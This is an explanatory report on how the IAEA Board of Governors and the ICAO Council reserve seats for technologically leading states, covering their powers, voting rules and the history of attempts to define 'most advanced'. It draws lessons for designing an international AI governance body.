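# Seats for technologically leading states on the IAEA Board and the ICAO Council, and what they suggest for an international AI body

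## What the IAEA Board and the ICAO Council do, and what a reserved seat is

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) are the United Nations system's organizations for nuclear energy and civil aviation. Each has a plenary, where every member state sits, and a smaller board, which runs the organization between plenary sessions. Some states have seats on the board because they lead in the relevant technology or industry. At the IAEA, these are the members "most advanced" in atomic energy, and at ICAO, they are the "States of chief importance in air transport". How much such a seat matters depends on what the board can decide, and the two boards have quite different powers.

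### The two agencies

A conference at UN Headquarters approved the IAEA's founding treaty, the *Statute*, on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. Article II requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. It does the latter mainly through safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The plenary, called the General Conference, meets once a year. In September 2026 it approved Timor-Leste's application to become the 182nd member, according to *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华声在线. The Board of Governors has 35 members and generally meets five times a year. It began with 23, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a negotiating history from the Vienna Center for Disarmament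 and Non-Proliferation. The outgoing Board fills 13 of the 35 seats, known as designated seats, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The General Conference elects the other 22 members.

ICAO is older than the IAEA. Its founding treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (the Chicago Convention), dates from 7 December 1944 and came into force on 4 April 1947. Article 44 lists the organization's many aims, including the safe and orderly growth of civil aviation, a "fair opportunity" for every state to operate international airlines, and the avoidance of discrimination between states. All 193 members sit in the Assembly, which must meet at least once every three years. The Council is a permanent body responsible to the Assembly. It had 36 seats until 12 June 2026, when an amendment raising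 the number to 40 entered into force, as ICAO announced in *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes extraordinary Assembly*. The Assembly filled the four new seats on 20 November. The enlarged Council will serve until the next regular election in 2028, according to the aviation writer Thome (2026) in *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*.

### What the Board of Governors decides

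Article VI.F of the IAEA Statute gives the Board broad authority to carry out the agency's functions, subject to its responsibilities to the General Conference. The Board has used this authority extensively. Fyhr, in a law article on the Board's constitutional foundations, argues that its practical role is even larger than the legal documents suggest, because their loose framework let it adapt to political changes.

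Much of the Board's importance comes from safeguards. It approves safeguards agreements, which set out what the agency's inspectors may see in a state and what the state must report. It also handles non-compliance under Article XII.C. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff and passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of nuclear material and equipment. Suspending the state's membership rights requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference on the Board's recommendation.

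The measures the Board can take itself would have little effect on a state that does not depend on agency assistance. A report to the Security Council is more serious because it can lead to sanctions. Article XII.C says that the Board "shall" report non-compliance, so on the wording, the Board's choice is whether to find non-compliance, and only its 35 member states can vote on that.

The Board also appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the approval of the General Conference, and approves the publication of the agency's safety standards, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page. The General Conference can admit a new member state only if the Board recommends it. The Director General drafts the budget and the Board submits it to the General Conference, which can approve it or send it back with recommendations but cannot change the figures itself. States outside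 the Board can therefore delay a budget if they have enough votes, but they cannot replace it with their own.

### What the ICAO Council decides

The Council's most important power is closer to legislation. Article 37 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* directs ICAO to adopt international standards and recommended practices on matters such as air traffic control, pilot licensing, airworthiness and the investigation of accidents. Article 54 gives that task to the Council, which issues the standards as annexes to the treaty. Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote of the Council to adopt an annex. The annex then goes to all member states and takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of the members register their disapproval in the meantime. A state that does nothing therefore in effect agrees, and 97 of the 193 members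 would have to object to block an annex.

A state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or thinks it necessary to keep different rules, can notify ICAO of the difference under Article 38. It has sixty days to do so when an existing standard is amended. The Council then tells all the other states. This makes the annexes less binding than they first appear, but departing from them can limit where a state's aircraft and pilots may fly. States must recognize each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them meet the minimum ICAO standards (Article 33). An aircraft whose certificate is endorsed as falling short of a standard can fly internationally only with the permission of the states it enters (Article 40). Over the high seas, the rules made under the Convention apply directly (Article 12). A country with an airline industry therefore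 has good reason to care who writes the annexes.

The work is often routine. The European Union (2026) noted in a March decision that the ICAO Council was about to adopt Amendment 20 to Annex 13, which covers accident investigation. The Union has only observer status, and only in certain ICAO bodies, so it could not vote on the amendment, but six of its member states sat on the Council at the time and could.

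The Council also decides legal disputes between states. If two states disagree about the Convention or its annexes and cannot settle the matter by negotiation, either can bring it to the Council under Article 84. A Council member that is party to the dispute may not vote. The losing side has sixty days to appeal, either to an arbitral tribunal or to the International Court of Justice, which has taken over the role the Convention gives to the Permanent Court of International Justice. An appeal normally suspends the Council's decision, but a ruling on whether an international airline is complying with the Convention stands unless the appeal reverses it. Member states must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final decision, and the Assembly must suspend the voting power of a state in default.

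Outside formal disputes, the Council reports breaches of the Convention to the members and, if the state concerned fails to act, to the Assembly. It has used this role against powerful states. The Council found that satellite navigation interference from North Korea and Russia violated the Convention, and the Assembly endorsed the finding and condemned both countries, according to AirlineGeeks' *Unanimous Support for CORSIA at ICAO General Assembly*.

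An ICAO Council seat carries less power over the budget than an IAEA Board seat, because the ICAO Assembly can change the Council's proposed budget in any way before voting on it. Under Article 53, a member state without a seat may still take part, without a vote, when the Council considers a question that especially affects that state's interests. A seat adds a vote, participation in all the Council's discussions, and a chance to serve on the Air Transport Committee, whose members the Council chooses from among its own representatives.

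### How the votes count

Every member of either board has one vote, and none has a veto. The Council elects its President for three years, and the President has no vote. The required majorities differ, as the table shows. Its last column assumes that every member votes.

| Board and decision | Majority required | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board: amount of the budget | Two-thirds of those present and voting | 24 of 35 |
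| IAEA Board: other questions | Majority of those present and voting, unless the Board has placed the question under the two-thirds rule | 18 of 35 |
| ICAO Council: adoption of annexes | Two-thirds of the Council | 27 of 40 |
| ICAO Council: other decisions, including disputes | Majority of all members | 21 of 40 |

The IAEA Board counts only the votes of members "present and voting", so an abstention makes a decision easier to pass. Decisions of the ICAO Council require a majority of all members, so a state that abstains or stays away has the same effect on the result as one that votes no.

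The table also indicates what the 13 designated members of the IAEA Board could do if they voted together. With all 35 states voting, they would be five short of an ordinary majority, so they could not carry a decision alone. They could block a budget, since 12 votes against are enough to deny it two-thirds. If only the quorum of 24 states voted, the 13 would have a majority and could carry an ordinary decision. This is not a forecast that they will act together, since they include China, Russia and the United States, which are not a natural voting bloc. No single leading state has special power once on the Board, so the influence these states get from the voting rules depends on how many of them have seats.

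### What makes a seat capability-based

A capability-based seat is a place on a governing board that a state holds because it leads in the relevant technology or industry. The state's vote counts the same as any other member's, which is the main point to remember when comparing such seats with other ways international organizations favour powerful members.

Article VI of the IAEA Statute, as it now stands, and ICAO's Article 50 describe the states that should have reserved seats without naming any. The UN Charter, by contrast, names the five permanent members of the Security Council, and removing one would take an amendment. The IAEA's drafters were willing to name countries elsewhere in the Statute, which could enter into force only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. A reserved seat depends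 on a description, so it can pass to another state when the facts change, at least on paper. In practice it may be close to permanent, because the Board can renew a one-year IAEA designation without limit.

A veto is a separate privilege that lets one state block a decision everyone else supports. The permanent members of the Security Council have both a guaranteed seat and a veto, while the IAEA and ICAO grant only the seat. Nor do the IAEA and ICAO weight votes, as the International Monetary Fund does by giving more votes to states with larger financial quotas. On the IAEA Board, the vote of the country with the most advanced nuclear industry counts the same as that of a country with no reactor.

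The line between a capability-based seat and a regional quota is less clear. A regional quota reserves seats for a part of the world, whatever the technical standing of its states, and both boards have seats that work this way or nearly so. But the IAEA rule combines the two ideas. The Board designates the ten most advanced members overall, plus the most advanced member from each area not represented among the ten. A state far behind the world's leaders can therefore hold a capability-based seat if it is the most advanced in one of those areas.

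"Reserved" is also a slightly misleading word for these seats, because a state can't simply claim one and must be judged to be a leader. At the IAEA the outgoing Board makes that judgment, so current members decide who stays. At ICAO the Assembly votes. The same treaty wording could produce quite different boards depending on which procedure is used.

Favouring technologically advanced states is in tension with sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing whatever their size or power. Article IV.C of the IAEA Statute bases the agency on that principle, yet Article VI favours the technologically advanced. One can reconcile the two provisions by saying that members have equal votes in the plenary and on the Board, and are unequal only in their chances of getting onto the Board. Many members have been uncomfortable with this answer. As Mayhew recounts, states,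 especially developing countries, were already arguing about fair representation before the agency existed. They have continued to argue about how many seats each region should have, which seats the Board should fill itself, and what qualifies a state for a seat.

### Why designers of AI institutions look here

Proposals for an international AI body often borrow from one of these agencies because the work would be similar. Checking whether states and companies keep to agreed limits on AI would resemble safeguards, and writing technical rules that hold across borders would resemble the work on ICAO's annexes. An AI body would also face a similar membership problem. A small number of frontier AI states, meaning those whose territory or companies hold the most capable systems or the computing power to build them, could make the body largely pointless by staying out. If they ran it alone, other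 countries would have little reason to accept its decisions. The IAEA and ICAO adopted a compromise decades ago that gives the leading states a privileged route to the board but only one vote each. Whether a similar rule could seat the leading AI states depends partly on whether they would settle for a seat without a veto, and partly on whether anyone can define "leading" in terms that the other members would accept.

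## How the IAEA designates the states "most advanced" in atomic energy

The IAEA Statute does not define "most advanced". Under the Statute, the states already on the Board decide each year which states qualify.

### The procedure in Article VI

Under Article VI.A.1 of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board first designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The criterion expressly includes the production of source materials (uranium and thorium), so a country's mines count as well as its reactors. The Statute also lists eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. For any area with none of the ten, the Board then designates the area's most advanced member by the same criterion.

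The number of designated seats depends on where the ten leaders are. If they come from five areas, the leaders of the three remaining areas also get seats, for a total of 13. If they came from six, the total would be 12 and the Board would have 34 members. The familiar figures of 13 designated seats and 35 Board members therefore result from the formula and are not fixed by the Statute. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, noticed the same feature in the original version of the rule. (Bechhoefer was a US diplomat and Stein a law professor, and both had worked on the negotiations for the United States.) Oddly, the Board would lose a seat if it decided that the leader of one of the remaining areas had risen into the world's top ten and displaced a Western European state. Western Europe would still have members among the ten, and the risen state's area would no longer need a separate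 leader.

The Board must make its designations at least sixty days before the General Conference's annual session. In 2026 it did so at its June meeting. The General Conference must then elect the remaining members with regard to fair representation "on the Board as a whole", which it could hardly do without knowing whom the Board had designated. A designated member serves from the end of that session to the end of the next one, and the Board can renew the designation.

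Article VI does not prevent a state from voting on its own designation. It also does not specify what evidence the Board should consider or provide an appeal for a state that thinks the Board has overlooked it.

The General Conference fills the Board's other 22 seats by election. Twenty are allocated by area: five to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, and one each to South East Asia and the Pacific and to the Far East. North America gets none. Of the remaining two seats, one goes to a state from the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Far East, and the other to a state from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific. Elected members serve for two years, and a state that has held one of the twenty area seats cannot win another for the following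 term.

Despite that bar, a state can move between designated and elected seats. The Board designated Belgium for 2024–25, and in September 2025 the General Conference elected it for 2025–27 (IAEA 2025, *New Members Elected to the IAEA Board of Governors*). This gives Belgium three consecutive years on the Board. Most elected members cannot do this and leave after two years.

### From "most important contributors" to "most advanced"

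The first plans for the agency favored the states that would contribute most to it. In March 1954, three months after President Eisenhower proposed the agency at the United Nations, the United States sent the Soviet Union an outline in which the "principal contributors" would sit on the Board. Bechhoefer and Stein report that the United States also raised the possibility of giving them special voting privileges on matters such as the allocation of fissionable material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb.

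The United States then worked out a full draft with seven other states: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Portugal, South Africa and the United Kingdom. All eight had fissionable material or large uranium resources. Their draft, dated 22 August 1955, provided for a Board of 16. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, and five to the principal producers and contributors of source material. The General Conference would elect the other six.

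The negotiators chose this arrangement because they expected the agency to act partly as a bank, taking in nuclear material from states that had it and passing it to states that did not. Bechhoefer and Stein divided the future members into three groups. A few states already made fissionable material in quantity and would probably never need the agency's help. Others had uranium or technical skill and would both give and receive. Most had neither and would mainly receive. The first two groups had ten of the 16 seats in the draft.

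The negotiators also considered stronger privileges. They gave up the idea of weighting votes by contribution, largely because nobody could say how to compare the value of different materials. They rejected permanent seats for the leading atomic powers because they could not find criteria that would hold for the long term. In July 1955 the Soviet Union still insisted that no state should have a privileged position in the agency, but by October it wanted the permanent members of the UN Security Council to be permanent members of the Board as well.

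The United States circulated the August draft to 84 states, and 40 sent comments. Starting in late February 1956, a working group of twelve states met in Washington to revise the text. It consisted of the original eight plus Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union. The proposals before it ranged from 16 to 24 Board members, according to Mayhew, and differed on how many of those members the outgoing Board should choose.

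India was the first to suggest dividing the world into eight regions, and the group adopted its list almost unchanged, renaming South America "Latin America" and East Asia "Far East". Africa and the Middle East formed a single area, and South Asia was a separate one. Some delegations wanted to specify which states belonged to each area, but the group did not do so. As a result, some members found decades later that they could not gain admission to any area.

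By April the group had agreed on a Board of 23, with 13 designated members and ten elected ones. It had also dropped actual contributions as a condition of a designated seat. The leading states now qualified by being "most advanced", so a country with a large nuclear programme could sit on the Board year after year without giving the agency any uranium.

### The objections

In its comments on the August draft, Israel complained that no other major international organization used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body. The method became more complicated in the text that came out of Washington, which had five kinds of seat instead of the draft's three: global leaders, area leaders, producers of source material, a supplier of technical assistance, and elected members.

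Others objected to the privilege itself, especially the seats for uranium producers. Burma feared that a few countries would have a "monopoly" on the Board. Denmark saw "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status", which is a fair description of the rule's effect, whether or not the rule is justified.

Egypt's objection was more practical. It argued that if superiority in atomic energy was to earn a state a seat, the countries claiming to be superior should have to prove it. Burma and Denmark objected to the principle behind the rule, and a supporter could answer that the agency needed the leading states more than it needed perfect equality. That answer does not address Egypt's objection, because even someone who wants the most advanced states on the Board needs a way to identify them, and the drafters never supplied one.

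The harshest criticism came from the Indian delegate in the working group, who warned that a few industrially advanced countries were likely to dominate the Board, and that this would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" the world had known. Indonesia had made a related argument at the UN General Assembly in 1955, cautioning against repeating the industrial revolution's division between countries that made goods and countries that supplied raw materials.

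Belgium, then one of the main uranium producers, replied on behalf of the suppliers. In a passage Mayhew quotes from the March 1956 record, it called them the states "without whom there would be no Agency" and claimed representation for them "as a right". The argument was that the agency could not work without their material, so they should help to run it. This was reasonable for an agency that was going to be a uranium bank, but it applied only to states that actually supplied the agency, and only while uranium was scarce. Neither condition was certain to hold, because the Statute did not oblige any producer to contribute and the negotiators expected many more countries to become large producers within about five years.

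Denmark and Iran tried to restore the link with contributions at the conference that settled the Statute, held in New York in September and October 1956. They proposed that the Board take a state's contributions into account when designating the most advanced members. The Danish delegate thought nobody in the room would want to give such a seat to a state that was unwilling to contribute. South Africa replied that contributions were difficult to evaluate, and that it would be hard even to decide which transactions counted. Denmark and Iran withdrew the amendment.

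South Africa's objection was sound, but it applies at least as strongly to the wording that survived. A delivery of uranium can be weighed and priced. It is harder to compare one country's reactors with another's mines and a third's laboratories, and the Statute gives no guidance on how to do it. The objection was therefore a poor reason to prefer technological lead over contributions. The new test did give the most advanced states security, since they could keep their seats however much they chose to contribute.

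The other attempts to change the composition of the Board failed too:

- Liberia wanted to split Africa and the Middle East into two areas. The conference rejected this by 31 votes to 15, with 20 abstentions.
- Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for two elected seats for the combined area. The vote was tied at 26 to 26, with 18 abstentions, so the amendment fell. Mexico had warned that Latin America would ask for the same if it passed.
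- The Philippines wanted to turn the three seats for producers and suppliers into elected seats, but did not press for a vote.

The twelve negotiating states defended their text together. The US delegate called it a finely balanced compromise in which no part could change without affecting the whole. India also accepted it, although it had spoken of colonialism. Its delegate reasoned that if India reopened the provisions it disliked, other states would do the same. The conference adopted Article VI by 71 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

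The critics won two concessions. The General Conference would consider a general review of the Statute at its fifth annual session, and it was clear from the debate that the review would cover the Board. The conference also gave all six elected places on the Preparatory Commission, the body that would set up the agency, to states from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

### The first Board, 1957

In 1957 there was no outgoing Board to designate members, so an annex to the Statute gave the task to the Preparatory Commission. The Commission had 18 members: the twelve states of the Washington working group and six that the conference had elected (Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Peru). It designated 13 Board members that summer, and the General Conference elected the other ten at its first meeting in October.

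The original rule provided for five global leaders, compared with ten today. The Commission chose Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. These states covered only three of the eight areas (North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe), so each of the other five areas received a seat for its own most advanced state.

A second clause, which members later abolished, added three more designated seats. Two went to producers of source material, chosen from Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. The third went to a supplier of technical assistance. A state with one of these three seats could not have the same kind of seat again the next year, so the seats rotated. The table, based on Mayhew's reconstruction, shows the result.

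| Route to the first Board | States | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| The five most advanced members | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | 5 |
| The most advanced member in each remaining area | Australia (South East Asia and the Pacific), Brazil (Latin America), India (South Asia), Japan (Far East), South Africa (Africa and the Middle East) | 5 |
| Producers of source material | Czechoslovakia, Portugal | 2 |
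| Supplier of technical assistance | Sweden | 1 |
| Elected by the General Conference | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Korea, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, Turkey | 10 |
| Total | | 23 |

The ten elected members were to serve two-year terms, except that five of the first ten had one-year terms. Elections could then replace half of the group each year.

The Commission mostly designated its own members. Of the 13 states it chose, all but Sweden sat on the Commission. The General Conference then elected five more Commission members, which left Belgium as the only one of the 18 without a place on the first Board. This does not prove that the Commission chose badly, since the working group had included the leading nuclear powers from the start and any honest list would have included them. But the states that wrote the rule were also the first to apply it, and almost all of them benefited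 from it. India's list of eight areas, for example, made South Asia a separate area, and India took the seat for that area's most advanced member.

The designated members also had a majority on the first Board, with 13 of the 23 seats. The Board made the next year's designations, so these states could decide who would succeed them if they voted together. The ten "most advanced" members could all expect to stay. Bechhoefer and Stein concluded at once that the top five had almost permanent membership for as long as they kept their lead.

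### The designated members in 2026

Later amendments raised the number of global leaders from five to ten and the number of elected members to 22, and abolished the special seats for producers and suppliers. The Board still has 13 designated members, but they now make up 37 per cent of it, down from 57 per cent in 1957.

The Board designated states for 2026–27 in June 2026. They are the members of the new Board that the General Conference did not elect: Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

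The European Union protested Russia's designation in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), which Ukraine, the United Kingdom and other countries joined. The EU said it was unacceptable that a designated member was violating the sovereignty and territorial integrity of another IAEA member, and argued that the Statute imposes obligations as well as granting privileges. But it acknowledged that the decision rested on Article VI.A.1. That article concerns only technology, so a state's conduct does not count, and its contributions have not counted since 1956.

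The Board publishes its choices in a short notice to the General Conference. Eleven of the thirteen states named in the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (2006) also appear in the notices of 2010, 2022, 2024 and 2025, and all eleven are on the Board again for 2026–27. The other two seats, one in Latin America and one in Western Europe, went to different states over these years. France, Germany and the United Kingdom held the remaining three Western European seats each time.

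| Year of designation | Latin American member | Fourth Western European member |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Argentina | Sweden |
| 2010 | Argentina | Italy |
| 2022 | Argentina | Switzerland |
| 2024 | Brazil | Belgium |
| 2025 | Brazil | Netherlands |
| 2026 | Argentina | Italy |

This pattern looks much more like states taking turns than a yearly measurement of technology. Nuclear programmes take decades to build, so the technological lead is unlikely to have passed from Belgium to the Netherlands in 2025 and then to Italy in 2026.

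The notices do not explain the choices or show which part of the rule each state was designated under. In 1957 the Board's paper separated the five global leaders from the five area leaders, but Mayhew found that the Board's papers never did so again. The recent notices list the thirteen names alphabetically.

One can infer from the rule which states are in most of the global ten places. An area gets its own leader only if none of the global ten comes from it, and then it gets just one. So if an area has two or more designated members, all of them must be among the ten. In 2026 this applies to eight states: Canada and the United States, the four Western Europeans, and China and Japan. The remaining five areas have one designated member each: Argentina, Australia, India, Russia and South Africa. Two of these must complete the global ten, and the other three are area leaders. Russia is surely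 one of the two and India is probably the other, but the Board has not had to say which two they are.

The same reasoning makes the Western European rotation look stranger. Under the wording of the Statute, whichever country has the fourth place must be one of the ten most advanced in the world. On this reading, Sweden, Italy, Switzerland, Belgium and the Netherlands were each in the top ten when they were designated. A notice that separated the two groups would have to make this explicit, and a country such as Brazil or Argentina could then ask why it ranked below the Netherlands. The question need not come up when all the designated states appear in a single alphabetical list.

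## Attempts to measure who is "most advanced" in nuclear technology

Between 1969 and 1997, IAEA members tried several times to define "most advanced". Their proposals ranged from a single measure, generating capacity, to a list of about 70 indicators. None of these definitions became part of the Statute.

### Counting capacity

In 1969 the Board set up a committee to review Article VI. Belgium told the committee that general technological advancement was not a sufficient test. It wanted to count installed nuclear generating capacity and activity in the fuel cycle, which runs from mining and enriching uranium to reprocessing spent fuel and storing waste. Mayhew recounts that Belgium proposed three categories of seats, two based on these measures and the third on a state's "manifold interests in or contribution to nuclear technology" for economic, social and scientific development.

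Anyone can check a country's capacity in megawatts, and much of the fuel cycle can also be counted. The Board could not have counted "manifold interests", so for the third category it would again have had to judge states by impression. Belgium's proposal was one of eight before the committee by February 1970. Italy's gathered the most support and led to an amendment that kept the words "most advanced".

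Spain proposed a simpler formula in June 1982, and the full text is in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1982). In each area, the Board would designate the states that had the most nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, using information the agency had verified. Spain also proposed merging the Far East with South East Asia and the Pacific, two of the eight areas. An area's maximum number of designated seats would be its number of member states divided by an agreed factor of at least four, plus one, rounded to the nearest whole number. With a factor of four, Western Europe's 23 members would have entitled it to as many as seven designated seats (23 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6.75), compared with the four it had at the time.

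Spain projected that 20 states would qualify for designation in 1983 and 23 in 1987, compared with 12 designated members in 1982. It expected 23 elected seats in both years, so the Board would have grown from 34 members to 43 and then to 46. The formula was partly meant to solve a problem within Western Europe, where, Spain said, several states were equally advanced and there were too few seats for them. It would have ranked these states by capacity, and the extra seats would have left fewer of them without a seat.

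Capacity is easy to verify, but it leaves out much of what the Statute requires the Board to consider, including uranium production. Zambia had pointed out in February 1982 that several African countries were important suppliers of source materials, even if they were not advanced in nuclear technology. Spain's formula gave them no credit for this. The formula would also produce a different Board today. Australia, a designated member for 2026–27, mines uranium but has no nuclear power plants. Italy, also designated, closed its last power reactors in 1990, while South Korea has more than 20 reactors and no designated seat. These cases could suggest either that capacity is too narrow a test or that the Board needs such a test.

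According to Mayhew, developing countries largely ignored the Spanish proposal. They were asking for more elected seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia, and a better way to identify the nuclear leaders did not help them get those.

### Six ways of sharing out the seats

An informal working group, set up at the General Conference's request and chaired by Brazil, took a different approach in 1988. It considered how to apportion the Board's seats among the areas, and its report described six models, each based on one factor:

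- the number of member states in each area
- population
- the level of nuclear power development
- nuclear research capability
- production of source materials
- assessed financial contributions, meaning the dues each member must pay

The distribution of seats depends heavily on the factor chosen. A paper by Argentina in the IAEA's 1987 report *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* gives the number of members in each area. Of the 113 members, 27 were in Africa and two, Canada and the United States, were in North America. If the 35 seats had been allocated by membership alone, Africa would have had about eight instead of about five, and North America would have had less than one. Allocating the seats by nuclear power would have had nearly the opposite effect.

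The working group concluded that its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor as the 'touchstone'" for an ideal Board. This was a fair objection to both Spain's formula and a simple count of members. But the group had looked at each factor separately, so its conclusion does not rule out a measure that combines several.

### A scorecard with weights

The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) contains a points system for judging candidates for designation, which Belgium circulated in an unofficial paper in May 1995. Aamodt, Binner and Böhm drew up the system in 1989, starting from a 1977 assessment by Goldschmidt, Haefele and Marshall and taking account of suggestions from countries competing for designation.

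Each state receives a mark of up to 7 on each of seven items. Its score is the sum of these marks, each multiplied by the item's weight, for a maximum of 217 points.

| Item | Weight | Share of the maximum total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy production and industrial capability | 7 | 23% |
| Fuel cycle | 7 | 23% |
| Nuclear safety and radiation protection | 5 | 16% |
| Nuclear research | 5 | 16% |
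| Contribution to international collaboration | 3 | 10% |
| Other applications, such as medicine and agriculture | 3 | 10% |
| Production of natural uranium | 1 | 3% |

Natural uranium carries the lowest weight, although Article VI expressly counts it. A country with excellent mines and nothing else would score 7 points out of 217.

According to the paper, small differences in the totals were not significant, and the Board should treat states with similar scores as essentially equal. This is sensible because the marks depend so much on judgment. It also means the scorecard cannot settle a close contest, which is where the Board would most need it. If several Western European states are tied, taking turns is a reasonable way to share a seat, which may partly explain why the fourth Western European seat rotates.

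In April 1995, the Philippines had submitted its own list, written by Carlito Aleta, the director of its nuclear research institute. It had ten criteria for a country's nuclear infrastructure and three for its record as an IAEA member. Aleta excluded the ability to make nuclear weapons because the agency is concerned with peaceful uses. A state would also not count as advanced if it failed to comply with agreements such as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. Several indicators took account of a country's size, such as nuclear medical centres per million people and research spending as a percentage of gross national product, so a small country could score higher on them than a much larger one.

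Members called both papers useful but could not agree on any of the criteria in them. In June 1995 the Board referred the problem to an expert group open to all member states.

### The expert group's list, 1995–97

The group worked for two years under two Japanese ambassadors, first Akao and then Ikeda. Its list, in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), has seven criteria and about 70 indicators. The group marked each indicator to show how measurable it was. A round bullet meant it could be counted if the statistics were available, a triangle meant it called for a yes/no answer or some kind of grade, and a diamond meant it would be difficult to evaluate in its current form. The table gives examples of the first two kinds.

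| Criterion | Countable indicators | Yes/no or graded indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuclear reactors | Number of power reactors; generating capacity, in total and per capita | Ability to design and build reactors; ability to manufacture major components |
| 2. Source material and fuel cycle | Annual capacity to enrich uranium; tons of heavy metal reprocessed per year | Technology for processing low-grade ore; ability to store spent fuel |
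| 3. Radiation protection and nuclear safety | None | Effective and independent regulatory system; training of personnel |
| 4. Research and development | Nuclear patents; researchers with doctorates; research budget | An internationally recognized programme |
| 5. Nuclear applications | Total production of radioisotopes; facilities authorized to use them | Use in medicine, agriculture and hydrology |
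| 6. Contribution to international collaboration | Training courses hosted; experts lent to the IAEA; payment of dues | None |
| 7. Safeguards and non-proliferation | None | Membership of the NPT; a comprehensive safeguards agreement |

Only two indicators received a diamond, both under criterion 7: a state's commitment to promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy and its commitment to universal nuclear disarmament. The group therefore thought it could count or grade nearly everything else, which was somewhat optimistic. Somebody has to decide what "effective" means before answering yes or no to whether a country has an "effective and independent" regulator, and all the safety indicators need a judgment of this sort.

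The group also put question marks against financial contribution to the IAEA, under criterion 6, and against all of criterion 7, because members disagreed about whether these belonged on the list. Both concern a state's conduct as a member more than its technology.

The Board debated the list of criteria in June 1997, as recorded in an addendum to the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997). Italy wanted financial contribution to count. India wanted to delete criterion 7, arguing that some NPT members were technically very advanced and others were not advanced at all. India also said that none of the nuclear-weapon states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, although they were surely among the most advanced.

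India had not joined the NPT and so had an interest in the outcome, but its argument was sound. A test that deducts points from the United States for lacking such an agreement is not measuring technology. One could still argue that a state should accept safeguards before it helps to supervise them, but that would be a reason for a separate eligibility condition. The Philippines had proposed one in 1995, which would have limited the Board to members of the NPT or a comparable regime.

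The Board's Chair reported "a fair measure of support" for the criteria and indicators, but the group could not agree on how to weight them. The Chair doubted that agreement was necessary "or perhaps even possible", and proposed that the outgoing Board use the list as non-binding guidelines. The proposal was part of a package that would also have enlarged the Board and assigned every member state to an area. No part of the package would take effect until the necessary amendment to the Statute entered into force.

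Reactions to the list varied widely. Morocco wanted to use all the indicators without weighting them. The Philippines was ready to accept the criteria immediately, despite their imperfections, if the Board actually followed them. Egypt asked for additions, including heavy-water laboratories and pilot plants for making fuel. China said the Board should not use the list at all, because members had not reached consensus on it.

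Morocco also pointed out that the criteria, unlike the number of seats, did not require an amendment. The Board could have adopted them on its own authority. But the European Union refused to break up the package, and Ikeda said that the guidelines had meaning only as part of it. The list was therefore tied to a much more bitter dispute over whether Israel belonged in the Middle East and South Asia group. The list might have failed even on its own, since China and India objected to it.

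In a draft summary of the debate, the Chair noted "a significant degree of support" for the criteria. Board members cut that passage and postponed the package until September. The package failed that autumn. The Board then told the General Conference that designation criteria were outside the mandate of the group consulting on the Board's size, according to the IAEA's record of a committee debate.

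### Why states that agree on criteria disagree on weights

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of weights mattered. Three states have undisputed marks from 0 to 7 for generating capacity, research and uranium production. One set of weights gives these indicators 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and another gives them 1, 2 and 3.

| State (invented) | Generating capacity | Research | Uranium production | Total, first weights | Total, second weights |
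|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 1 | **28** | 16 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 2 | 25 | 23 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | **26** |

State A's first total, for example, is (3 × 7) + (2 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 28. Under the first weights, A ranks as the most advanced and C as the least. The second weights reverse that order. If all three indicators count equally, the totals are 11, 12 and 10, and B ranks first. Each state can therefore choose weights that put it first.

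The example also shows why Morocco's suggestion would not have avoided the problem. If "without weights" means that every indicator counts equally, each field's weight depends arbitrarily on how many indicators it has. The expert group wrote 21 indicators for the fuel cycle and four for radiation protection and safety, so counting them equally would give the fuel cycle about 30 per cent of the total and safety about 6 per cent. In the 1989 scorecard the shares were 23 and 16 per cent. If "without weights" means that Board members should read the list and form their own opinions, each member will apply weights that nobody else can see.

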